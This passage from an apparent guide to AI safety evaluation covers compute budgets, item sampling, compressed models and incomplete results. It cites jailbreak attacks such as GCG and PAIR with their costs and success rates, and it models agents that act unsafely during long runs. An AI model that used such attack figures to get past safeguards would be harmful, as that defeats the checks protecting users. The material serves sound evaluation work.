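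The study's own budget is also limited, since its attacks stop after at most ten steps, compared with 500 in the GCG example. If an attack hasn't reached a 50% success rate by then, the study records the compute required as infinite. These runs are censored, however, so the data show only that reaching 50% takes more compute than was tested.

Even the expensive gradient-based attacks cost only two to eight cents per request, at $1.50 per GPU-hour. They took three to ten GPU-hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes of GPU time per request. A fivefold difference in cost would hardly deter anyone from attacking models of this size, although it could matter more for large models or long agent attacks.

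### When a larger budget adds little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. A test of medical advice may therefore need only a modest budget, while a hacking test is likely to need a large one.

But a level curve can also mean the model is using its tokens badly. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of HealthBench cases that passed their threshold rose from 50% to 78%. This assumes that someone can recognise the best answer, which a patient often can't do but someone trying to break into a server can.

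A fault in how the harness chooses between answers may also keep a larger budget from raising a score. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five inexpensive models wrote three programs for each problem and then judged which was best. On average, they scored 8.6 points lower than with a single answer. The judging stage sometimes returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program when that happened turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

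Long attempts usually bring diminishing gains. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems. They compared each agent's progress with the gain expected from restarting many times and keeping the best result. Several agents improved faster than expected from restarting at first, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen behind that expected gain on average.

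On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens did better than either one long session or ten short ones. The difference in ratings implies that the three sessions would beat the single long one about 82% of the time. An agent that has stopped improving in one session may still do better with a fresh start, so a team should try a few new sessions before treating that score as the agent's limit.

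Agents' performance curves seem to flatten sooner than humans'. METR (2026) draws them this way in a note on measuring ability and considers this accurate for most tasks today. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do everything a patient expert could.

Attackers also face costs, so a model that could succeed only with an enormous budget may not be a practical threat. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again at large ones because attempts that will never succeed keep running.

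Take an invented set of 100 attempts:

| Token limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $95 | 10 | $9.50 |
| 20 million | $305 | 40 | $7.63 |
| 50 million | $635 | 50 | $12.70 |

The 20-million limit gives the lowest cost per success. UK AISI suggests using this low point to choose a budget, but the success rate is still rising there, from 40% to 50% in this example. If $C(b)$ is the total cost at budget $b$ and $S(b)$ is the success rate, then at the lowest point of a smooth curve

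$$\frac{S'(b)}{S(b)} = \frac{C'(b)}{C(b)}$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as a larger budget costs more, so the success rate must still be rising. The cheapest budget is therefore a reasonable guide to what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but testing at that budget underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve.

As the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford budgets that only governments and large companies can afford now. If prices halved every year, 50 million tokens would cost as much in a little over four years as 2.5 million do now. A safety evaluation that has to remain valid for several years should therefore consider budgets larger than those affordable today.

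### Finding a budget that is large enough

UK AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. This involves checking whether a model can still solve harder tasks when given more compute. If it can, a low score may just mean the budget was too small. The institute hasn't yet settled on a standard way to find the minimum budget.

Copying a budget from earlier work is difficult. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that describe how someone ran one of these benchmarks, and 42 didn't give a token limit. A small team can instead use its own logs to draw a capability curve and check how steep it is at the end. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope over the last doubling of the budget, $B$:

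$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They treat a curve as nearly flat if $g$ is below one percentage point per tenfold increase. In the practice-server example, the score rose from 20% to 25% over the last doubling, so $g$ is about 17 points. The team should report that the model succeeds in at least 25% of attempts and that the curve was still rising steeply.

With 200 attempts, it is hard to show that a curve is flat. A single extra success in the last doubling adds half a percentage point to the score and makes $g$ about 1.7, which is above the threshold. Suppose 60 attempts have succeeded by the halfway point and none of the other 140 succeed after it. By a standard rule of thumb, this is still consistent with a success rate of up to 3/140, or about 2%, among those 140 attempts at 95% confidence. A rate that high would add 1.5 points to the score and make $g$ about five. The real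 uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The team can learn more from a probe with a much larger budget, such as giving the model one attempt, with 50 million tokens, at each of ten tasks chosen at random from those it hasn't solved. At the prices UK AISI paid, this would cost between about $100 and $600, far less than raising the budget for a whole set of benchmarks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $46,000 even at ordinary budgets.

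On a shared cluster, time may be the tighter limit. If the model writes about a tenth of the tokens and reads the rest, as in the MLE-bench example, it writes about five million tokens in a 50-million-token attempt. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 17 hours to write that many at its top speed. The attempt might just fit into a 24-hour job, but tool calls and slower generation could easily push it over the limit.

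If the model solves even one of the ten tasks, it has an ability that the smaller budget missed. If it solves none, the team learns less, because ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on such tasks. Some tasks may also need more than 50 million tokens, and UK AISI notes that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions.

The team could also extend its curve as a straight line. If the score in the practice-server example kept rising by five points per doubling, it would reach about 43% at 50 million tokens. This estimate helps the team decide whether to run a larger test, but the rate may change before that point. UK AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, but still lists their reliability as an open question.

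## What can be cut when not every test can be run?

The best cut is usually to run fewer items from each test, picked at random, because a team can calculate in advance how much precision it will lose. Dropping a whole test leaves a type of harm unexamined. Using a smaller model, a compressed copy or a weaker attack changes what the team measures, and the team can't tell from the results by how much.

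### Fewer items

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $p$ of requests, and a team tests it on $n$ requests picked at random. The chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the model fails once in 1,000 requests, a test of 100 items has only a 9.5% chance of catching a failure. To have a 95% chance, the team needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

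which is about 3,000 items. If the team sees no failures at all, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes all 100 test items may still fail on up to 3% of similar requests. If it passes all 400 HarmBench items, the bound falls to 0.75%, or up to 750 harmful answers per 100,000 such requests.

These formulas assume that the items are a random sample of the requests that matter, that they are independent and that the judge catches every harmful answer. Real tests often break all three assumptions. Attackers choose their own requests, so a clean HarmBench score says little about requests unlike those in HarmBench. If the 100 items are really 20 requests in five wordings each, they contain less information than 100 separate requests. With $m$ wordings per request and a correlation $\rho$ between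 their outcomes, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. A correlation of 0.5 reduces 100 items to 33 and raises the bound from 3% to 9%. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the bound for 100 independent items rises to 3.75%.

Small samples give imprecise estimates even when failures are common. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests could have a true success rate anywhere between 42% and 58%. Most of the datasets they examined have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some researchers used as few as 40 of them, often without explaining how they chose. This makes more work for other teams, who have to rerun the older methods on the same subset to compare a new defence with them. Beyer and colleagues also note that small datasets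 let researchers test ideas quickly and can still reveal large effects.

Evaluators can also estimate rare failures from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely the model is to produce a harmful output for each query, even if it doesn't do so in the test. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so 1,000 queries can give a forecast for 100,000. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the sample, and they can't cover kinds of requests missing from it.

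### Choosing the most informative items

A team that only needs to rank models can run far fewer test items if it chooses ones that separate the models well. HELM, a large static test that took up to 4,200 GPU-hours per model, was an early target for such cuts. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that 100 to 200 times less computing ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, gives every model a low-compute test, then tests only the leading ones more thoroughly. A hundredfold cut would reduce HELM's longest runs to 42 GPU-hours.

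In 2024, tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for designing exams. In a common version, each model has an ability $\theta$, and each item has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model succeeds on an item is

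$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Researchers first estimate $a$ and $b$ from the answers of models that have taken the full test. A new model then answers a few items, which give an estimate of its $\theta$ and so of its score on the rest. The most useful items for estimating $\theta$ are those with the highest information:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

An item the model has a 50% chance of passing provides about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating item it has a 99% chance of passing.

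*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six safety benchmarks, with $\theta$ standing for how safely a model behaves. One version picks each new item based on the model's earlier answers. It reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation above 0.90 (1 is a perfect match), using at least 80% fewer items on every benchmark where that level was attainable. On AIR-Bench 2024 it cut up to 99.9% of the prompts, leaving about six of 5,694. But AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six prompts can't show whether a model is safe in all of them.

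Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets that work for any model. They left out items whose responses barely varied, which with 77 models means items that every model handled safely or every model failed. Such items are useless for ranking those 77 models, but a new model could fail one of them.

A ranking also doesn't show how safe the models are. Three models that fail on 0.1%, 1% and 5% of requests have the same ranking as three that fail on 5%, 10% and 30%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on the same answers from six models. On average, two wordings put about 95% of model pairs in the same order, but the measured rate of harmful answers in HarmBench's copyright category varied by 39.6 percentage points.

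Agent tests allow much smaller savings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, where pass/fail results vary most. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The agents' ranking stayed close to that of the full tests, but estimates of their scores were less reliable. When the agents used a scaffold that was absent from the earlier data, the best estimates explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in an easier comparison.

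The method needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents. It also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a scientific coding test, had only four among its 65. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability and recommends a full run after any large jump in capability. In a test of dangerous abilities, the filter would remove tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, though a new model's success on one of those could be the most important result.

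*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. The table gives its median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, when each agent attempted only 100. A failure here is a problem the agent didn't solve.

| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Error in estimated success rate, points | Failures found | Cost |
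|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 27 | $45 |
| Spread across categories of task | 1.8 | 29 | $47 |
| Medium difficulty for other agents | 12.6 | 40 | $63 |
| Judged hardest by a language model | 25.8 | 53 | $80 |

Choosing the hardest tasks found almost twice as many failures as choosing at random, but it made the agents look far worse than they were. Spreading tasks across categories gave the best estimate of performance in this comparison, although on a set of programming competition problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. A safety team should therefore use a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a separate, targeted sample to find examples of failures, and report the two separately.

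### Fewer repeats

Repeats are the cheapest thing to cut if the team only wants an average score. With $m$ items and $k$ attempts at each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts at the same item. More items reduce both terms, but more attempts reduce only $\sigma_w^2/k$. If a team can afford 200 attempts, one attempt at each of 200 tasks therefore gives a more precise average than five attempts at each of 40.

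But a single attempt can miss unlikely behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, it will probably refuse in a single test, but someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Most studies of attacks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token and so gives the same answer every time. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model may look safe under greedy decoding and still produce harmful answers in normal use.

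Sampling more answers takes little time once an optimised attack has run. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, GCG takes 24 minutes per request, and ten answers of 512 tokens to the finished prompt would take about one more minute. A team short of time can run the attack once and sample several answers. It should check the successes by hand, because false alarms become more likely with more answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 safe answers.

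### Fewer tests and predicted scores

Dropping a test saves all of its cost, and a team could try to predict the missing score from the model's other results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a tool called BenchPress for this. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23% of the table. BenchPress converts each percentage score $s$ to $\ln(s/(100-s))$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ as

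$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_b + u_m \cdot v_b$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model is above or below it, and $\beta_b$ is the same for the benchmark. The last term measures how well the model's strengths match the benchmark, using only two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. The program fits these numbers to the known scores.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Using five well-chosen benchmarks lowered the median error to 3.93 points, but this figure counts the five measured scores as predictions with no error, and it comes from the same table they used to choose the five. In a stricter test, BenchPress used only data from models released before the one it was predicting. With five known scores for each of 27 newer models, its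 median error was 4.83 points.

Errors of this size may be acceptable for comparing general ability, but they are too large for many safety decisions. With a four-point error, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time can look the same as one that does so 5% of the time. Safety scores may also be harder to infer than most. Models that do well on one benchmark in the table tend to do well on the others, but a benchmark named "Safety" was among the five that fit this pattern least.

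A model can also have a weakness that no earlier model had, for example because of a fault in its safety training, and scores on mathematics and coding wouldn't reveal it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that predicting a benchmark's score doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary, since running it also shows where the model fails. Predictions are more useful for deciding what to run. BenchPress gives a 90% range for each score, and a team could prioritize the safety tests with the widest ranges.

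### Compressed models and shorter answers

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how compression and limits on reasoning length affect safety. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States trained two small reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and to keep their reasoning to a requested length. They then tested the models on 60 requests designed to get round a model's safety training.

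With 8-bit compression, the models generated text 45% to 50% faster on these requests, and their safety scores fell by 3% to 7%, or only about two to four answers. With 4-bit compression and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe answers fell from 40% to 10%, or from 24 answers to six, which is hard to attribute to chance. Balaji and colleagues used one greedy answer per request. The judge model that scored the answers had also supplied the training signal, so the scores may partly reflect how well the models had learned to satisfy that judge.

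Compression can make a model look more or less safe, so a team can't apply a standard correction to results from a compressed model. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests at full precision and 71% at 8 bits, which made the compressed model look slightly safer. A team that has to test a compressed model in place of the original should also run a random sample of items on the original and compare the answers item by item. If the company will release the compressed version, the team should test that version.

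Balaji and colleagues' models also gave safe answers more often when they could reason for longer. A limit of 512 tokens would therefore make these models look less safe than they are with 3,600. In a test of dangerous abilities, a short limit, like any other small token budget, is more likely to make a model look safer than it is. If the final answer is cut short, a judge could call a safe answer harmful, because a model may start to comply and then change course. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish its answer.

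A smaller model from the same family is a poor substitute for the large one, because *Risk Under Pressure* found a 20-fold difference in resistance to one attack. Whatever the team changes to save computing time, it should hold the other settings constant. In Beyer and colleagues' tests of GCG, removing the system message (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 47%. That drop is five times the effect of 8-bit compression, and removing the message saves almost no computing time.

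### Cheaper attacks

A team can save compute by running fewer steps of an attack. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can achieve a substantial success rate with far fewer than its usual 500 steps. The team can see how much the last steps add by recording the success rate throughout the attack. It should give every model the same number of steps.

Another option is to replace GCG with an attack that needs less computing, such as PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 passes of text through the model and 500 gradient calculations per request for GCG, compared with up to about 60,000 passes, plus judging, for PAIR. But different attacks find different weaknesses. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, remains vulnerable to PAIR, so a team that ran only GCG would overestimate the model's safety. Running two different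 kinds of attack for a modest number of steps each is probably more informative than running one in full.

The team can also run PAIR, which takes less compute, on every request and use GCG only on the requests where PAIR fails. If PAIR succeeds on 40% of the 400 requests in the earlier example, GCG takes 95 node-hours instead of 158. The team can then report how often at least one attack succeeded, but not how often GCG would have succeeded alone.

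### Setting priorities before the run

A team that sees results before deciding what to cut may keep the tests that support what it already believes. It is better to write down the order of work in advance, starting with a small random sample of every test on every model. This first pass shows where problems are likely and leaves no type of harm entirely untested.

Suppose a team has 200 node-hours to test two 70-billion-parameter models in three ways. Based on the running times from the earlier examples, running all three tests on both models would take 401 node-hours.

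| Test | Everything, both models | First pass for each model | First pass, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static HarmBench test | 5 node-hours | all items | 5 node-hours |
| GCG attack | 316 node-hours | 60 of 400 requests | 47 node-hours |
| Practice servers | 80 node-hours | one attempt at each of 40 tasks | 16 node-hours |
| Total | 401 node-hours | | 68 node-hours |

After reserving 40 node-hours for crashes and faulty runs, the team has 92 left for more thorough testing. That is enough for either all the remaining attempts on the practice servers and about 70 more GCG attacks, or about 230 more GCG attacks and no further server attempts.

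The 60 GCG requests should cover every category of harm. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, divided more than 200,000 prompts into 20 groups by language and type of risk, then randomly sampled 1% of each group, for a total of 1,993 prompts. Sampling the same percentage of every group leaves few prompts in the small ones, so a team should also set a minimum number for the most serious harms.

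After the first pass, the team can divide the remaining computing time with a rule from survey statistics. The number of items for test $h$ should be proportional to

$$w_h\sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{c_h}}$$

where $p_h$ is the failure rate in the first pass, $c_h$ is the cost per item and $w_h$ is a weight for how grave the harm is. The team should fix the weights before it sees any results. If a test found no failures, the formula would give it no more items, so the team should use the upper bound of $3/n$ instead. Suppose one test found no failures in 60 items and another, at the same cost per item, found 30. With equal weights, the clean test gets 0.44 times as many further items as the other. If its harm is five times as grave, it gets 2.2 times as many.

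A team also needs to fix its stopping rule in advance. Suppose a model fails on 3% of items, and the team will accept it if the observed failure rate is below 2%. If the team checks once, after 200 items, it will wrongly accept the model about 15% of the time. If it checks after every 50 of those items and stops as soon as the rate is below 2%, that rises to about 35%. Stopping at the first failure instead makes the estimated rate too high on average. If the true failure rate is 1%, dividing one by the number of items run gives an average estimate of 4.7%. Stopping at the first confirmed success can still make sense in a test of dangerous abilities, if the team only wants to know whether the model can do something at all.

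The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed number of items or when the budget runs out. This works only if the items run in random order, so that the completed ones are a random sample of the full list. If the list starts with simple requests and ends with hard ones, a run that stops halfway will include no hard ones. The team should save the shuffled order and use it for every model, switching models after each block of perhaps 20 items, so that an early stop leaves nearly the same items completed for each.

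Slow items can still bias the sample. If a job has 20 minutes left and the next attack needs 24, the program should save its progress and leave that attack for the next job. If it skipped ahead to a faster one, the completed items would include too many quick attacks.

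## How should a partly completed evaluation be analysed and reported?

A team with an incomplete evaluation should report both the rate among the items that finished and the range of possible rates for the full set. If 280 of 400 planned requests finish and the model answers 42 of them harmfully, the observed rate is 15%, but the rate for all 400 could be from 10.5% to 40.5%. The team can often narrow that range if it knows why each result is missing.

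### What is missing, and why

An evaluation can lack attempts, items, whole tests or whole models. Missing attempts make a model look safer when the measure is the number of requests on which it failed at least once. If a model answers a request harmfully in 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 67% with five attempts but only 36% with two. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for models used in engineering design, avoids this problem by scoring all models the same way within a task. It averages repeated runs on five of its seven tasks and uses a single run for every model on the other two, where some repeats are missing.

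Missing tests distort averages across tests. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in a static test and 35% under an adaptive attack has an average of 20%. If the attack never ran, the average over completed tests is 5%. When whole models are missing, the model ranked safest may only be the safest of those small enough for their evaluations to finish.

*TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from biomedical tables, counts missing results by cause: too little GPU memory, too little system memory, the time limit, a program crash or a mixture of these. A safety team on a shared cluster would also need categories for preemption, node failure and an exhausted allocation. Knowing the cause helps the team judge whether the missing results would have resembled the completed ones.

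A power cut that stops a few jobs at random does little harm, because the remaining results still represent the whole. Statisticians call the lost results "missing completely at random". They use "missing at random" when the chance of losing a result depends only on things the team has recorded, such as the length of the request. Long requests may then be missing more often, but the missing long requests resemble the completed long ones. The hardest case is when results are missing because of what the test measures. If a judge program crashes on long, detailed answers, and a model's harmful answers tend to be long and detailed, the crashes remove harmful answers from the results.

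A team can check for some of these links. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard lacked complete results. The gaps were unrelated to model size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns dropped those models, which was reasonable with only 4% missing. But a team can check only what it has recorded, so it can't compare the missing scores themselves with the rest.

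Time limits rarely remove results at random. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine breakdown. They ran each method on 49 datasets and tuned it in three ways, making 1,470 experiments, each limited to 15 hours. About 10% failed, mostly on datasets with very many records or variables. On one dataset with more than 54,000 records, one method needed 65 hours in a preliminary run and another needed seven minutes. Every memory failure came from two of the ten methods.

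Those were fairly small statistical models running on ordinary processors, but safety evaluations have the same problem. The missing results tend to come from the largest models, the longest agent tasks and the attacks that need the most compute. In Agents' Last Exam, for example, runs reached the time cap twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest.

The resulting error can go in either direction. If long tasks give an agent more opportunities to do harm, losing them makes the model look safer than it is. But when attacks stop as soon as they succeed, the unfinished requests are mostly those where the attack was failing, so the attack success rate among finished requests is too high.

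Some failures leave no gaps in the results. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined benchmarks for methods that trace a fault in a large software system to its cause. One method returned its input columns in their original order on every case tested because of a change in other software, and the benchmark scored this list like any other answer. In another part of the benchmark, a duplicated column heading in 50 files cut a different method's accuracy from 67% to 43%. Neither fault produced an error message or reduced coverage. Checking whether a method's answer repeated the order of the input would have revealed both. A similar check in a safety evaluation is to look for identical or empty answers, since a judge may mark hundreds of empty answers as safe.

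### The range that missing items allow

Suppose a team plans $N$ requests, completes $n$ and finds $u$ harmful answers. If it assumes nothing about the others, the rate $p$ for the full set must satisfy

$$\frac{u}{N} \le p \le \frac{u + (N-n)}{N}$$

The lower limit is the rate of harmful answers if every missing answer would have been safe, and the upper limit is the rate if every one would have been harmful. In the example, the limits are 42/400 = 10.5% and (42 + 120)/400 = 40.5%. The range is always as wide as the share of items missing, here 30 percentage points, so a team that completes 95% of its items has a range of only five points.

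The range is wide because it allows for extreme cases. A team can make it more useful by working out how bad the missing results would have to be to change its decision. Suppose the team will reject the model if it answers at least 20% of the 400 requests harmfully. That threshold is 80 harmful answers, so 38 of the missing 120 (about 32%) would have to be harmful. This is about twice the observed rate of 15%, and the team has to judge whether the missing results could plausibly be that much worse.

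The types of request that are missing can help answer this. In the earlier HarmBench example, requests with a passage of context took twice as long to attack as the others. Suppose the harness ran the fastest requests first and produced these results:

| Type of request | Planned | Finished | Harmful answers | Rate among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Copyrighted text | 100 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
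| With context | 100 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 400 | 280 | 42 | 15% |

The overall rate of 15% gives too little weight to requests with context, on which the model does worst. Applying each type's rate to all the planned requests of that type gives 20 + 20 + 40 = 80 harmful answers, or 20%.

This estimate assumes that the unfinished requests of each type resemble the finished ones. It also relies heavily on the 20 finished requests with context, 8 of which got harmful answers. That result is consistent with a true rate from 22% to 61% for such requests, and this uncertainty alone would put the overall rate between 15.5% and 25%.

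If a little computing time is left, the team can pick 20 of the 120 missing requests at random and finish them. Suppose six of the 20 answers (30%) are harmful. Applying that rate to all the missing requests gives 10.5% + 0.3 × 30% = 19.5% overall, with a plausible range of about 15% to 26%. Finishing a sixth of the missing requests therefore narrows the range from 30 points to about 11. The team has to finish all 20, because dropping the slow ones would recreate the original problem.

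### What a random run order adds

If the team shuffled the requests before it started and stopped only because the allocation ran out, the 280 finished requests are a random sample of the 400. The 95% margin of error for the full set is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

which comes to 2.3 points, so the rate for all 400 is probably between 12.7% and 17.3%. Shuffling takes no computing time, and it reduces the range from 30 points to less than five. The second fraction under the root makes the margin shrink to zero as the team approaches the full set. To estimate the rate for similar requests outside the set, the team should leave that fraction out, which gives a margin of 4.2 points.

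Running requests in random order doesn't help with those that started and timed out. Suppose 100 of the missing requests never started, and the other 20 each hit a one-hour limit. The 300 that started are a random sample of the 400, but 20 of their outcomes are unknown. The harmful share of those 300 is between 42/300 = 14% and 62/300 = 20.7%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for all 400 is roughly between 12% and 23%.

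The 20 timeouts therefore add more uncertainty than the 100 requests that never started, so if the team has computing time left, it should probably finish the timed-out requests first. The team can only know this if its results file records the two groups separately instead of listing all 120 as "missing".

### Comparing models with different gaps

Two models' overall rates aren't comparable if the models completed different items. Suppose model A finishes all 400 requests and gives 60 harmful answers, or 15%. Model B, which is larger and slower, finishes 280 and gives 28 harmful answers, or 10%. On those same 280 requests, A also gives 28 harmful answers. B's apparent advantage comes entirely from the 120 requests it didn't finish, on which A gives its other 32 harmful answers, a rate of 27%.

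Comparing models on the items they all completed removes this error. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) used this approach to check whether a small set of search tests ranks models in the same order as three much larger benchmarks. Each comparison included only the models and tasks that the small set and the larger benchmark shared, and the rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher.

Using the same requests for both models also makes the comparison more precise, because requests that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. If A and B disagree on only 12 of the 280 shared requests, six in each direction, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 2.4 points. It would be about five points if the team treated the results as two unrelated samples.

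However, the comparison covers only the shared requests, so it doesn't show which model is safer on the other 120, where A did much worse than usual. The number of shared items can also fall quickly as the team adds models. If ten models each complete a different random 90% of 400 items, only about 140 items are common to all ten. Running every model in the same shuffled order avoids most of this loss. Comparing the models two at a time keeps more items, but each pair is then compared on different items, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.

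Dening and colleagues analysed their 1,470 experiments in two ways. Their main analysis used every successful run, although some methods had failed on some datasets. They then repeated it using only the datasets on which all ten methods had succeeded, and their main findings didn't change. This is good evidence that the findings didn't result from comparing methods on different sets of datasets. But neither analysis could show how a method would have performed on the datasets where it failed, which were often the largest.

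A benchmark can instead rank failed runs below every successful run on the same dataset. *TabBioMed* does this for the 21 models that can in principle run on all 94 of its datasets. The order of these models stayed the same when failures were instead tied with the worst success. *TabBioMed* also plots each model's performance against the share of datasets it completed, so readers can distinguish a model that does well on a few datasets from one that does moderately well on nearly all of them.

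Giving failures the worst rank makes sense when users need a model that works within a given budget. It is also cautious in a test of harmful behaviour, because a missing answer counts as harmful. But in a test of dangerous abilities, it makes a model look safer, as does scoring timeouts as failures.

### Agent runs that stop partway

When an agent run stops early, the time before it stopped still provides information. Suppose a team runs an agent ten times, for up to six hours each, and records when it first does something unsafe. The agent does so in three runs, after one, two and four hours. A node failure ends two other runs after three hours. The remaining five reach the six-hour cap without an unsafe act.

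Counting the two lost runs as safe gives a rate of 3/10 = 30%, but assumes that neither would have become unsafe in its last three hours. Dropping them gives 3/8 = 37.5%, but discards three hours of safe behaviour from each.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses each run for as long as the team observed it. At each time $t_i$ when an unsafe act occurs, let $n_i$ be the number of runs still under observation and $d_i$ the number that become unsafe. The estimated share of runs with no unsafe act by time $t$ is

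$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Time | What happens | Runs under observation just before | Estimated share still safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | one unsafe act | 10 | 90% |
| 2 hours | one unsafe act | 9 | 80% |
| 3 hours | node failure ends two runs | 8 | 80% |
| 4 hours | one unsafe act | 6 | 66.7% |
| 6 hours | five runs reach the cap | 5 | 66.7% |

The estimated chance of an unsafe act within six hours is therefore 33%. A simpler calculation gives the same figure. Of the six runs that continued past three hours, one became unsafe. If the two lost runs each had the same one-in-six chance, they would have added an average of a third of an unsafe run to the three observed, and 3⅓ out of ten is 33%.

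The small number of runs matters more here than the choice of method. A 95% interval around the estimate runs from about 12% to 73%. If the team assumes nothing about the two lost runs, the share of the ten that would have become unsafe lies between 30% and 50%. These figures cover only the first six hours, and the agent might still do something unsafe after that.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the team treats finished runs as interrupted ones. Suppose the five safe runs had completed their task after three and a half hours instead of reaching the cap. They can no longer become unsafe, so they should stay in the count as safe until the end, and the estimate remains 33%. If the team removed them at three and a half hours, the only run still under observation would be the one with the last unsafe act, and the estimated chance of an unsafe act would rise to 100%.

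*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) makes this distinction in a benchmark for robots that move objects between bins. The benchmark measures how long each successful placement takes. An attempt that runs out of time might have succeeded with more time, so Arkhangelskiy treats it as censored. If the robot drops an object where it can't retrieve it, the attempt can never succeed, so it counts as taking infinitely long. Sessions with no successes also stay in the data.

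Arkhangelskiy calculates uncertainty by resampling whole sessions, because placements in the same session share a starting arrangement and tend to go well or badly together. A safety team that runs several attempts at each task should likewise resample whole tasks. One number may not be enough to compare systems, since one robot policy in the benchmark came third by average time but first by its chance of beating a human's time. If one agent tends to act unsafely early and another late, the team should report the rate of unsafe behaviour at several times, such as one, three and six hours.

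### When the reason for stopping is related to the outcome

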